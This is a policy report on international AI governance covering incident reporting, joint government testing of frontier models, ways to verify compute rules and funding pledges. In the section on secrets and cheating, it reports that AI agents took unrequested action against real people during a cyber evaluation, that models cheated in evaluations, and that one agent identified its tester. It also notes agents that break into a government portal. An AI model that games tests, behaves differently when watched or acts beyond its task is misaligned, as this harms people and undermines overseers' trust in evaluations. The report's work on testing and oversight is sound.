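A report about a break-in can help the next intruder if it describes a flaw that the victim has not yet repaired, and it also reveals something about what the developer's model can do. Reports should therefore give different information to different recipients. The operator of the damaged system needs the technical details, while a foreign government mostly needs to know what happened, when, and whether it is over. The EU Code already separates the first facts from the later analysis. Even a short alert would still reveal that a model broke into a system, so governments would probably insist on exempting agents that armed forces or intelligence services use in secret.

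Reporting may also lead to punishment. Australia set up a task force that will examine, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. A company that expects its report to start a prosecution will take legal advice before reporting. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which resembles its approach to breaches of personal data. Act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A law could offer firmer protection by barring prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving them free to investigate the event. An alert between governments could likewise state that the sender accepts no responsibility.

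Late reports also attract blame. Albanese criticised OpenAI for the breach, for taking "way too long" to report it, and for sending the news to a public mailbox. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, perhaps partly because a clear deadline protects a company that meets it from criticism for being slow.

A harder objection to answer is that companies and governments will not send the reports that matter most. According to The Straits Times, mistrust and the absence of private companies from the talks make it doubtful that the United States and China would use their alert system. Others can sometimes disclose an incident that a company or government has not reported. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it. The EU Code also requires companies to follow media and police reports and to give users and other outsiders a way to report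 incidents. But these safeguards failed in the Medicare case because the victim had not noticed anything.

Governments could make failing to report incidents riskier by requiring every developer to state each year how many it found and how it looked for them, even if it found none. Anthropic gave a statement of this kind at the October hearing, where its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites. A false statement would be easier to punish than a missing report, but someone outside the company would need access to the logs to show that the statement was false.

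## Can governments test frontier models together?

Testing a model before release may reveal a danger that an incident report would describe only after something had gone wrong. Government institutes have tested AI models together since 2024, but so far they have learned more about how to test than about which models are safe. No government has promised to accept another's results, and no agreement between governments makes a model's release depend on a joint test.

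### The first joint test, in 2024

The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a pilot joint test in October and November 2024 on behalf of a new network of such institutes. The network's account (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) is a good guide to what a joint test involves.

Participants first choose a risk to test, though the pilot deliberately used harmless subjects: school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. They then agree on the tasks and on settings such as how random and how long the model's answers may be. The pilot's tasks came from public benchmarks (standard sets of questions). Participants also need access to a model. The institutes used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so they did not have to ask a company for an unreleased one. All three institutes ran the mathematics and reading tests,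 only the American institute ran the language test, and technical staff met weekly to compare their work.

| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes had tried to run the mathematics test in the same way. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Their results still differed by more than five percentage points. When they exchanged code and output logs, they found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and that they had set different limits on response length. After they fixed these differences, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

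The gap in reading comprehension scores arose because the American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Neither approach is wrong, but for a dangerous ability the higher score is probably the one that matters, since an attacker will also try several ways of asking.

The last step is to decide what to publish, which was easy with a public model and a mathematics test. The institutes also discussed registering their methods before future tests and agreeing on how to report negative results.

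### Languages and agents

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, published in February 2025, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The same nine took part in a third exercise in July 2025, described in the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise.

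The third exercise was the largest and tested AI agents, which plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked through about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with about 1,200 tools. They behaved safely much less often than models had in earlier tests of conversation. In their best languages, the two agents passed about 57% and 35% of the time. The best results for particular combinations of model and risk were 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise. The models and topics were different, so the comparison is only rough evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

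Two other AI models acted as judges, and people who spoke the languages checked their verdicts. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages, the judges were too lenient. An institute that relied on an AI judge could therefore pass an agent that another institute using human reviewers would fail.

In the other half, the British, Australian and EU teams tested the hacking ability of two open models. They started from identical settings, then varied them one at a time. More randomness made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. The teams also found faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so they may have underestimated both models.

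The finding about text limits did not hold for long. A year later, the AI Security Institute found that giving agents more compute changes their measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move, according to a summary in its *Updates on AISI's work*. A protocol that fixed the 2025 limit would have made newer models look weaker than they were.

### A network without China

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government, which took over as coordinator, said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping "safety" from the name may also suit governments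 that dislike the word, since a country can help improve measurement without saying how much risk it would accept.

The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In July 2026 they completed their first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide advises independent testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show what it can do.

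China is not a member. The institutes can still test Chinese models whose weights are public, and in July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of how well one of them, Kimi K3, could hack. They judged it behind the leading closed American models. The AI Security Institute had found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on such tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such tests are useful, but they usually happen when anyone can already download the model. To test a Chinese model before release, the institutes would need the developer's agreement and probably Beijing's.

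### Four pledges at rising cost

"We will cooperate on testing" could mean four quite different things. The table lists them from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Pledge | What a government gives up | What exists on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share methods | Staff time and some know-how | The network's guide; open testing software; British agreements with Australia and Canada |
| Run common tests | Control over how to test, and some secrecy | Three network exercises; British–American tests of individual models |
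| Recognise each other's results | The right to insist on its own test | Nothing in force; an aim in British–Canadian plans and an Australian proposal |
| Make release depend on the result | The freedom to let a company launch when it likes | No shared rule |

Institutes already share many of their methods. Britain has published much of its testing software, and its agreement with Australia, signed in Canberra in May 2026, covers research findings and may lead to staff exchanges. The United States has said it wants to do something similar with China. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to tell each other how best to test advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. This is only an expectation and has no date, so nobody could show that either government had failed to meet it. An exchange would still be useful, because the two countries could compare how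 they test for the same danger without handing over a model.

Common tests are most useful on new models. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the reports that November and December. Smout and Piper reported for Reuters that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called in November 2026 for more international cooperation of this kind.

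Recognition would save companies from taking the same test ten times, and would help countries whose institutes are too small to test every model. Britain and Canada plan to develop compatible security standards "to enable recognition", according to their October agreement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Australia may need recognition sooner. On 10 November its government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee has since suggested that companies training models abroad could meet this requirement through the network of institutes. Parliament has not yet made the requirement law.

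The 2024 mathematics results suggest what a recognition pledge would need. A government that had accepted Singapore's first figure would have accepted a software error. A pledge could guard against this as follows:

> Each participating government will accept another participating institute's test of a frontier model as meeting its own requirement for the same test. The testing institute will send the others its results, code and logs within 10 days of finishing. Any institute may repeat the test within 30 days. If the two scores differ by more than the margin fixed in the test protocol, the institutes will find the cause and issue a corrected result within another 30 days. A result expires after six months, or when the developer changes the model. Governments may disregard the results of an institute that withholds its logs.

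The draft passes all five parts of the test, because losing recognition is a penalty that doesn't require a court. Its main difficulty is that a foreign government could learn from the logs what a model can do, and a developer might agree to testing in its home country only if the logs stayed there.

Conditional release is much harder, because governments would have to agree on how bad a result must be to stop a launch. They have not managed this since their ministers took up the question in Seoul. Opinion in the G20 is also against it. Weeks before Xi's September visit to Washington, all its members endorsed American guidelines that discourage new AI regulators and encourage governments to weigh the downsides of delaying new products, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The guidelines also favour closer cooperation between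 governments and companies in vetting new technology, which leaves room for joint tests. Even the Australian plan, as announced, would only require a company to allow an evaluation, not to pass it.

### Who lets the testers in

All of these pledges except an exchange of methods depend on access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute has no legal power to demand access and relies on the companies' goodwill. They credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

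This goodwill looked uncertain in September 2026. The institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The episode suggests that a company's promise of access may not hold if its own government objects. A pledge on common tests would therefore need the American government's agreement as well as the companies'.

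Two companies have offered outsiders a different kind of access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within an AI company, in an essay on 12 September. Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). In a second essay in November, Amodei included independent evaluators among his principles for legislation.

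An embedded evaluator could find problems that testing before release would miss. OpenAI's agents broke into Medicare's portal during an internal test, and no examination of a finished product would have prevented that. Someone with access to the company's logs might at least have noticed sooner. The Australian committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, which seems about right.

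Such an evaluator also depends heavily on the host. A company that chooses the evaluators, pays them and approves what they publish can learn a great deal from them while telling the public very little. Both pledges come from companies, so they give no foreign government a right to the findings. To become a rule, a pledge would have to specify who appoints the evaluators, what they may see, when they start, and which authorities they must tell about a serious danger. The last point matters most for other countries, because an evaluator in San Francisco who could report only to the company's board would be no use to the Australian government.

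### The standards due before Miami

The British institute is also supposed to supply a shared text. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises details of new international standards "for discussion" before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. As of 4 December, the institute did not appear to have published them.

The AI Security Institute published its most recent text on the subject, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, on 12 October 2026. The institute argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now arise earlier, while a model is still in development. It wants to work with developers and others, including its American counterpart, on good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

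The Miami document may well be firmer than this, because the Prime Minister has since put AI safety at the top of his G20 agenda. But a technical institute can't create duties for foreign companies, or even for British ones. Its standards would become rules only if governments or companies adopted them and set dates. They could do this country by country. Narayan said on 3 December that Britain would develop technical standards with India and others, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. India is not in the network, so this would widen the group.

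OpenAI also called for national and international standards that complement each other, common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September. An American lead would make Washington's support more likely, but it might make Beijing less willing to adopt the standards.

### Secrets, leaks and models that cheat

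Secrecy limits what the public can learn even from a successful test. The report on the 2025 exercise calls the models A to F, so a hospital choosing an agent cannot tell which one leaked sensitive information most often. Withholding the names was fair because the institutes were studying their own testing methods and their samples were small. A pledge meant to protect the public would have to require that models be named, at least after the developer has had time to fix a fault.

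Publishing the tests can be dangerous. A set of questions that measures whether a model can help make a nerve agent is partly a guide to making one, and developers could train their models to pass it. Canada's institute has proposed what it calls selective disclosure, in which testers would explain their purpose and method openly but withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking, along with successful ways around a model's safeguards. The American standards agency NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data the agency keeps private, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Both approaches protect the tests but make the results harder for other countries to check. Institutes that trust each other can share the hidden questions, but the United States and China could probably share only the less sensitive ones.

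Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without being asked to. The institute had given them internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its work by 1 October. If one of the most experienced institutes can lose control of a test, running it in ten countries multiplies the risk. A joint protocol should therefore set minimum security, and the most dangerous tests might be better run in one place with visiting staff.

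Some models behave differently, or cheat, when they are being tested. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In an earlier experiment, its staff put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed test environment. Despite their precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can identify its tester could behave well until the test is over. More realistic tasks make a test harder to recognise, as participants in the 2025 exercise noted, and reading the full record of an agent's steps can expose cheating that a final score does not show. Neither method can prove that a model performed as well as it could. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, which is a reason to be careful with any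 rule that treats passing a test as permission to release.

Tests also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 the institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended network. It then built harder simulations with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the Centre cautioned that the result does not show the models could evade a capable security team. Even so, the hardest test available in the spring was obsolete by December, and its replacement can no longer distinguish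 the two strongest models. If a text agreed in Miami named a particular test, it could be useless by the time leaders met in Manchester. It would be better to name the institutes that choose the tests and require them to publish a new version every six months.

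## Which AI rules could be verified today?

Governments can already check whether a company has published a report on time, and they can find most very large data centres from space. They cannot yet establish how much compute a secretive state used to train a model, or what it does with the model afterwards. This matters because rivals are unlikely to follow a burdensome rule if they can only trust each other to comply. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the aim of a good check as showing each government that the other is following the rule, while both protect their most important secrets.

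### When a secret breach does not pay

A check does not have to catch every breach. A state that weighs up cheating will keep a rule if

*gain from a secret breach < chance of detection × loss if caught*

Suppose a state would gain 10 from a secret breach and lose 40 if caught. To deter the breach, the chance of detection must exceed 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. Several weak methods could reach that figure together. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of exposing the breach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

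False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time, and a state loses as much from a false accusation as from a true one, an honest state has an expected loss of 4. The chance of detection must then exceed 35%.

This simple model leaves out a state's fear that its rival is already cheating and that staying honest would mean falling behind. If the state puts that danger at another 10, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from 25% to 50%. The loss of 40 also depends on other governments being willing to impose it. If a secret model promised lasting military superiority worth more than 40, even certain detection would not deter cheating. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, an AI leader that expected such an advantage would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

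*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of large-scale AI into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer produced its models in the way it declared, that the models have the properties the rule requires, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so even excellent inspections of known sites achieve little if a state can hide another site.

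### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can find data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site a tenth of that size has coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one a hundredth of the size fits into a 12-metre container. The paper's 10-megawatt detection limit is based on a single test, in which software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

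Governments can use satellites without each other's permission. But the images do not show what the chips are doing, and a state can disguise a building. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. The records belong to power companies, so foreign inspectors would need the companies' cooperation. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers power monitoring ready for rough detection but says nobody has published its false-alarm rate.

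### Following the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to count. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and Epoch's search for large data centres located only 15% of the chips.

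Records become less reliable when chips change hands. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the effectiveness of document checks as low, because sellers can forge papers and hide behind complicated company structures. Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that smugglers ship anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time, often through a shell company in a third country. A single large shipment could therefore fill a data centre close to the smallest size that satellites can recognise.

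A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the owner may have sent it by a roundabout route. The method also fails if someone takes over the server, and it can't find a chip still in a warehouse.

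The cost would be tiny for a company like Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari, drawing on the same earlier study, estimates less than $1 million for set-up and several years of maintenance.

The chip industry's trade association nevertheless called such requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push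 to curb China's access to AI chips*. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track their advanced chips, in the annual defence bill (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

This system would serve American export controls and would need changes before it could support an agreement with China. Beijing would have to trust keys and servers under American control, and Washington would want equivalent information about chips China makes itself. Even with those changes, both governments would learn only which country a chip was in, not what it was computing.

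### Inspectors in the data centre

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the owner's declaration. The sample can be small. If 10% of the chips at a site are fakes, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

Inspectors still have to recognise fakes. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the case, the scheme used non-working copies, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers that had already left for China. One of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore test whether the equipment works and check who is showing them round. Inspecting by video costs less, but AI can now fake live video. Avellar and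 Grunewald suggest giving the staff unexpected instructions, such as holding up a code.

Another of their ideas requires no visit. An official picks a chip at random and tells its owner to deliver it to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A chip secretly in another country would be unlikely to arrive in time.

Counting hardware should expose fewer secrets than the proposed inspections of biological sites would have. But a count does not show what the chips are doing, and inspectors can't count chips at a site they don't know about. International nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because they relied heavily on routine visits to facilities.

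### Hardware that records the work

To learn what the chips have been doing, inspectors need a record that the owner cannot alter. They could get it from the chips themselves, from devices on the cables between chips, or from sensors that measure power use. A check on a training run might then go as follows:

1. The developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals during training. It also deposits a digital fingerprint of each snapshot, so that it cannot change one later unnoticed.
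2. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random and repeat that part of the training on computers that both sides trust. They should arrive at something very close to the next snapshot.
3. Inspectors use the sensor readings to estimate how much computation the site performed in total. If the declared work does not account for all of it, the chips have been doing something else.

Parts of a verification system already exist. The H100 chip counts its own operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and Ansari thinks they would do little to stop a determined owner from falsifying them. Software that identifies AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy when owners cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on owners who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes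 a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips, but the record would only be raw evidence for others to analyse.

Ansari, citing earlier work, expects leading chip firms to need 18 months to four years to develop counters secure enough for a treaty, and the counters to take another four years to become common. If the firms started now, the counters would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Devices outside the chip might arrive sooner because owners could add some of them to existing machines. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater could probably get around both kinds of device until research advances substantially.

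### People who know

Insiders can reveal a breach without any new technology. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready" but say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are.

The more insiders a project has, the more likely it is that one will report a breach. As a rough calculation, if each insider has an independent 1% chance of reporting, 29 insiders are enough to raise the chance of detection above the 25% in the earlier example, and 100 raise it to 63%. A large training project could easily involve 100 people, but a state could give a small military project to a dozen officers chosen for their loyalty.

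Governments can encourage people to report violations. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to pay people who report illegal chip exports 10–30% of the resulting fines and protect them from dismissal (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill still needed House approval. It would be much harder to protect a Chinese or American engineer who reported a state project to foreigners. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers, but the staff might have rehearsed beforehand. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other country's permission, but they may be unable to show it without revealing how they got it.

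The table compares the methods. The readiness ratings for whistleblowers and interviews come from Baker and colleagues. The others come from Ansari, except for the 10-megawatt limit, which comes from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their cooling plant | Small or disguised sites; what the chips do | Usable now above about 10 megawatts |
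| Power data | Heavy, constant electricity use | The difference between AI and other heavy users | Usable now for rough detection |
| Chip sales records | Who bought how many chips | Smuggling and resale | Trade data usable now; a full registry is near-term |
| Location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | Chips in storage; what they do | Near-term |
| Inspection | The number and identity of chips at a known site | Hidden sites; past work | Usable now |
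| Hardware that records workloads | What the chips did | Chips without the hardware | Still needs research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any breach that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Usable now, with unclear effectiveness |

### How large is a training run?

The draft rule on testing at the start of this report sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and does useful work at 40% of that speed, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing a run of that size in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, they draw about 40 megawatts. That is four times the 10-megawatt limit, so satellites should find the site unless someone has disguised it.

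Developers also learn to get the same result from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold each year, after two years they need a ninth of the computation.

| Case | Chips | Power at 1.4 kW each | Power at 1 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW | 29 MW |
| Same result two years later, efficiency doubling each year | 7,200 | 10 MW | 7 MW |
| Same result two years later, efficiency tripling each year | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 3.2 MW |
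| As the previous row, but training for a year | 880 | 1.2 MW | 0.9 MW |

The chip speed is roughly that of an H100. Newer chips are faster, so a developer needs fewer of them, though each also draws more power. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for power is nearer to 1 kilowatt per H100, which lowers the result without changing the conclusion. The 40% is a working assumption. The yearly gain in efficiency is the least certain input and has the largest effect, but even if efficiency only doubles each year, the site shrinks to about the limit of what satellites can detect.

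A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date. After two years of threefold annual gains, a developer could match the original model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and a rule set at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. The largest companies are also scaling up their training. Ansari reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, which would make it 16 times larger in two years. The threshold would then cover many models that are no longer at the frontier and miss small ones with the capabilities that originally worried governments.

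Experts could revise the number every year, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol revised their limits. That would correct the rule's coverage but make compliance harder to check, since inspectors would have to find smaller sites after each reduction. A cap of 10²⁴ operations, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose as part of a treaty to halt the development of AI beyond human ability, would require inspectors to find sites with about 290 chips. The million untraced chips would be enough for more than 3,000 runs of that size at once.

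Developers can also stay below a threshold by improving a finished model with further training, using a large model to teach a smaller one, or giving a model more computation when people use it. Some start-ups have trained fairly small models on computers across continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. If that works for larger models, there may be no single large site to find.

### Matching rules to methods

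Whether inspectors can check a rule depends mostly on whether a breach would need something large and visible.

| Rule | Best available check | What could escape | Checkable today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report by a set date | Anyone can look for it | False or missing contents | Yes, that it appeared |
| Declare every large data centre | Satellites, power data, sales records, visits | Disguised sites; chips split among small sites | Mostly |
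| Cap the compute used in training | Inspections, records of workloads, search for hidden chips | Small sites; falsified records | Only with a cooperative developer |
| Ban a use, such as AI-run cyberattacks | Insiders, intelligence, traces left by the attack | Secret use on a few chips | Rarely |

A ban on a particular use of AI is the hardest of these rules to verify because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that inspectors could be confident about such work only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. Even then, a user might disguise a forbidden task as a permitted one.

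A declaration of data centres is the most useful rule that governments could check with present methods. It might read:

> By 31 March each year, each participating government will tell the others the location, power capacity and number of AI chips of every data centre in its territory that can supply more than 25 megawatts to those chips. If another participant presents evidence of an undeclared site, the government will explain the site within 30 days. If doubts remain, inspectors from two other participants may visit within a further 30 days to count the chips, but they may not examine the chips' software.

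The 25-megawatt limit is well above the point where satellite detection begins to fail and below the power that the 10²⁶ run needs today. The draft passes the first four parts of the five-part test but has no penalty, although a government that refused a visit would attract suspicion. Its main weakness is that Washington and Beijing would probably both want to exempt military sites, which would give a cheater an obvious place to put its chips.

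Although this rule would not slow anyone down, it would give each side some warning of how fast the other was building, which might reduce the fear of secret cheating.

### Human control of military decisions

Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions. Few AI rules would be harder to verify than one requiring this. To an outside observer, an attack looks the same whether an officer studied the target for an hour or pressed a button after two seconds. A system that recommends targets to an officer might need only a settings change to fire without the officer's approval, so an inspector who approved the system could not know how it would work a few days later.

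Counting chips does not help either. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. The best evidence would be a log of who approved each attack and what they knew at the time. Armed forces keep such logs secret, and a government could fabricate a convincing one afterwards.

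In a war, a commander could gain a lot by breaking the promise to make faster decisions, with almost no chance that the enemy could prove it. An army might still keep the promise because it doesn't want to lose control of its own weapons, which reduces the gain from breaking it.

Governments could still make similar promises that outsiders could check. Each could publish the order that requires a human decision, define a major operation, and specify the rank of the officer who must approve it. They could also invite observers to an exercise, or agree to share records after an accidental attack. Outsiders would then know that a policy existed and that officers had trained for it, but not whether anyone followed it in combat.

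### How soon could better checks be ready?

Researchers disagree more about what will work in a few years than about what works today. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo also considers rules on AI development verifiable and wants governments to support work on the tools. Baker and colleagues make the most detailed case for optimism. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, they outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they had identified. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet built or tested many of these technologies. The finished devices would also have to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services.

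An Oxford Martin School study led by Harack was optimistic about verification even though, according to IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance*, it deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics.

The doubters think that solving one problem can make another worse. The War on the Rocks article argues that a measure that gives more assurance may also expose more secrets, and that protecting those secrets leaves more doubt. Better AI analysis lets inspectors detect more breaches, but also lets them infer more about things they have no right to know. Domestic opponents can then use any remaining doubt to demand more inspection. According to the article, the numbers in the 1963 dispute over a few annual inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and no instrument could have settled them.

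Ansari adds that governments can build recording hardware into most new chips only while a few firms make the chips, and that this period may end before the hardware is ready.

The doubters seem right that a strict cap on training could not be reliably verified against a determined great power. Hidden sites are already possible, and gains in efficiency will make them easier to hide. The doubters' case is weaker for declarations and warnings, where a moderate chance of detection may deter cheating and missing a small site does less harm. The optimists may be right that recording hardware can work, but that depends on research that has to start years before the hardware is needed for a treaty.

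The research is also politically difficult, because neither Washington nor Beijing would trust a recorder that the other had built alone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. The countries could begin this work before agreeing on a cap. A joint trial at one ordinary data centre in each country, with engineers from both sides trying to deceive the equipment, would show how far the optimists are right.

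## What would a funding pledge have to contain?

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models. A rule on testing or reporting would restrict few of their businesses, but their governments would still have to pay for officials to answer alerts or run tests. An offer of computing power, training or a working AI safety institute would give them a clearer reason to sign. This matters at the G20, where India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa could each block a text.

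To be a rule, a funding pledge has to state who pays, how much, by when and what counts as payment. Many AI funding announcements give little more than a total.

### What governments asked for

IT-Online reports that in the written consultation before the UN Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. However, the question, reproduced in the OECD's submission (2026), asked respondents to choose up to four themes for urgent action. Safety and capacity-building were separate options, so a government could pick both. The result shows what governments most wanted to work on, but not whether they would accept a safety rule in exchange for money.

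At the Dialogue's launch, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for meaningful steps to close the gaps in AI infrastructure and skills, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The co-chairs' summary of the Geneva session, published in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, calls sustained investment "essential".

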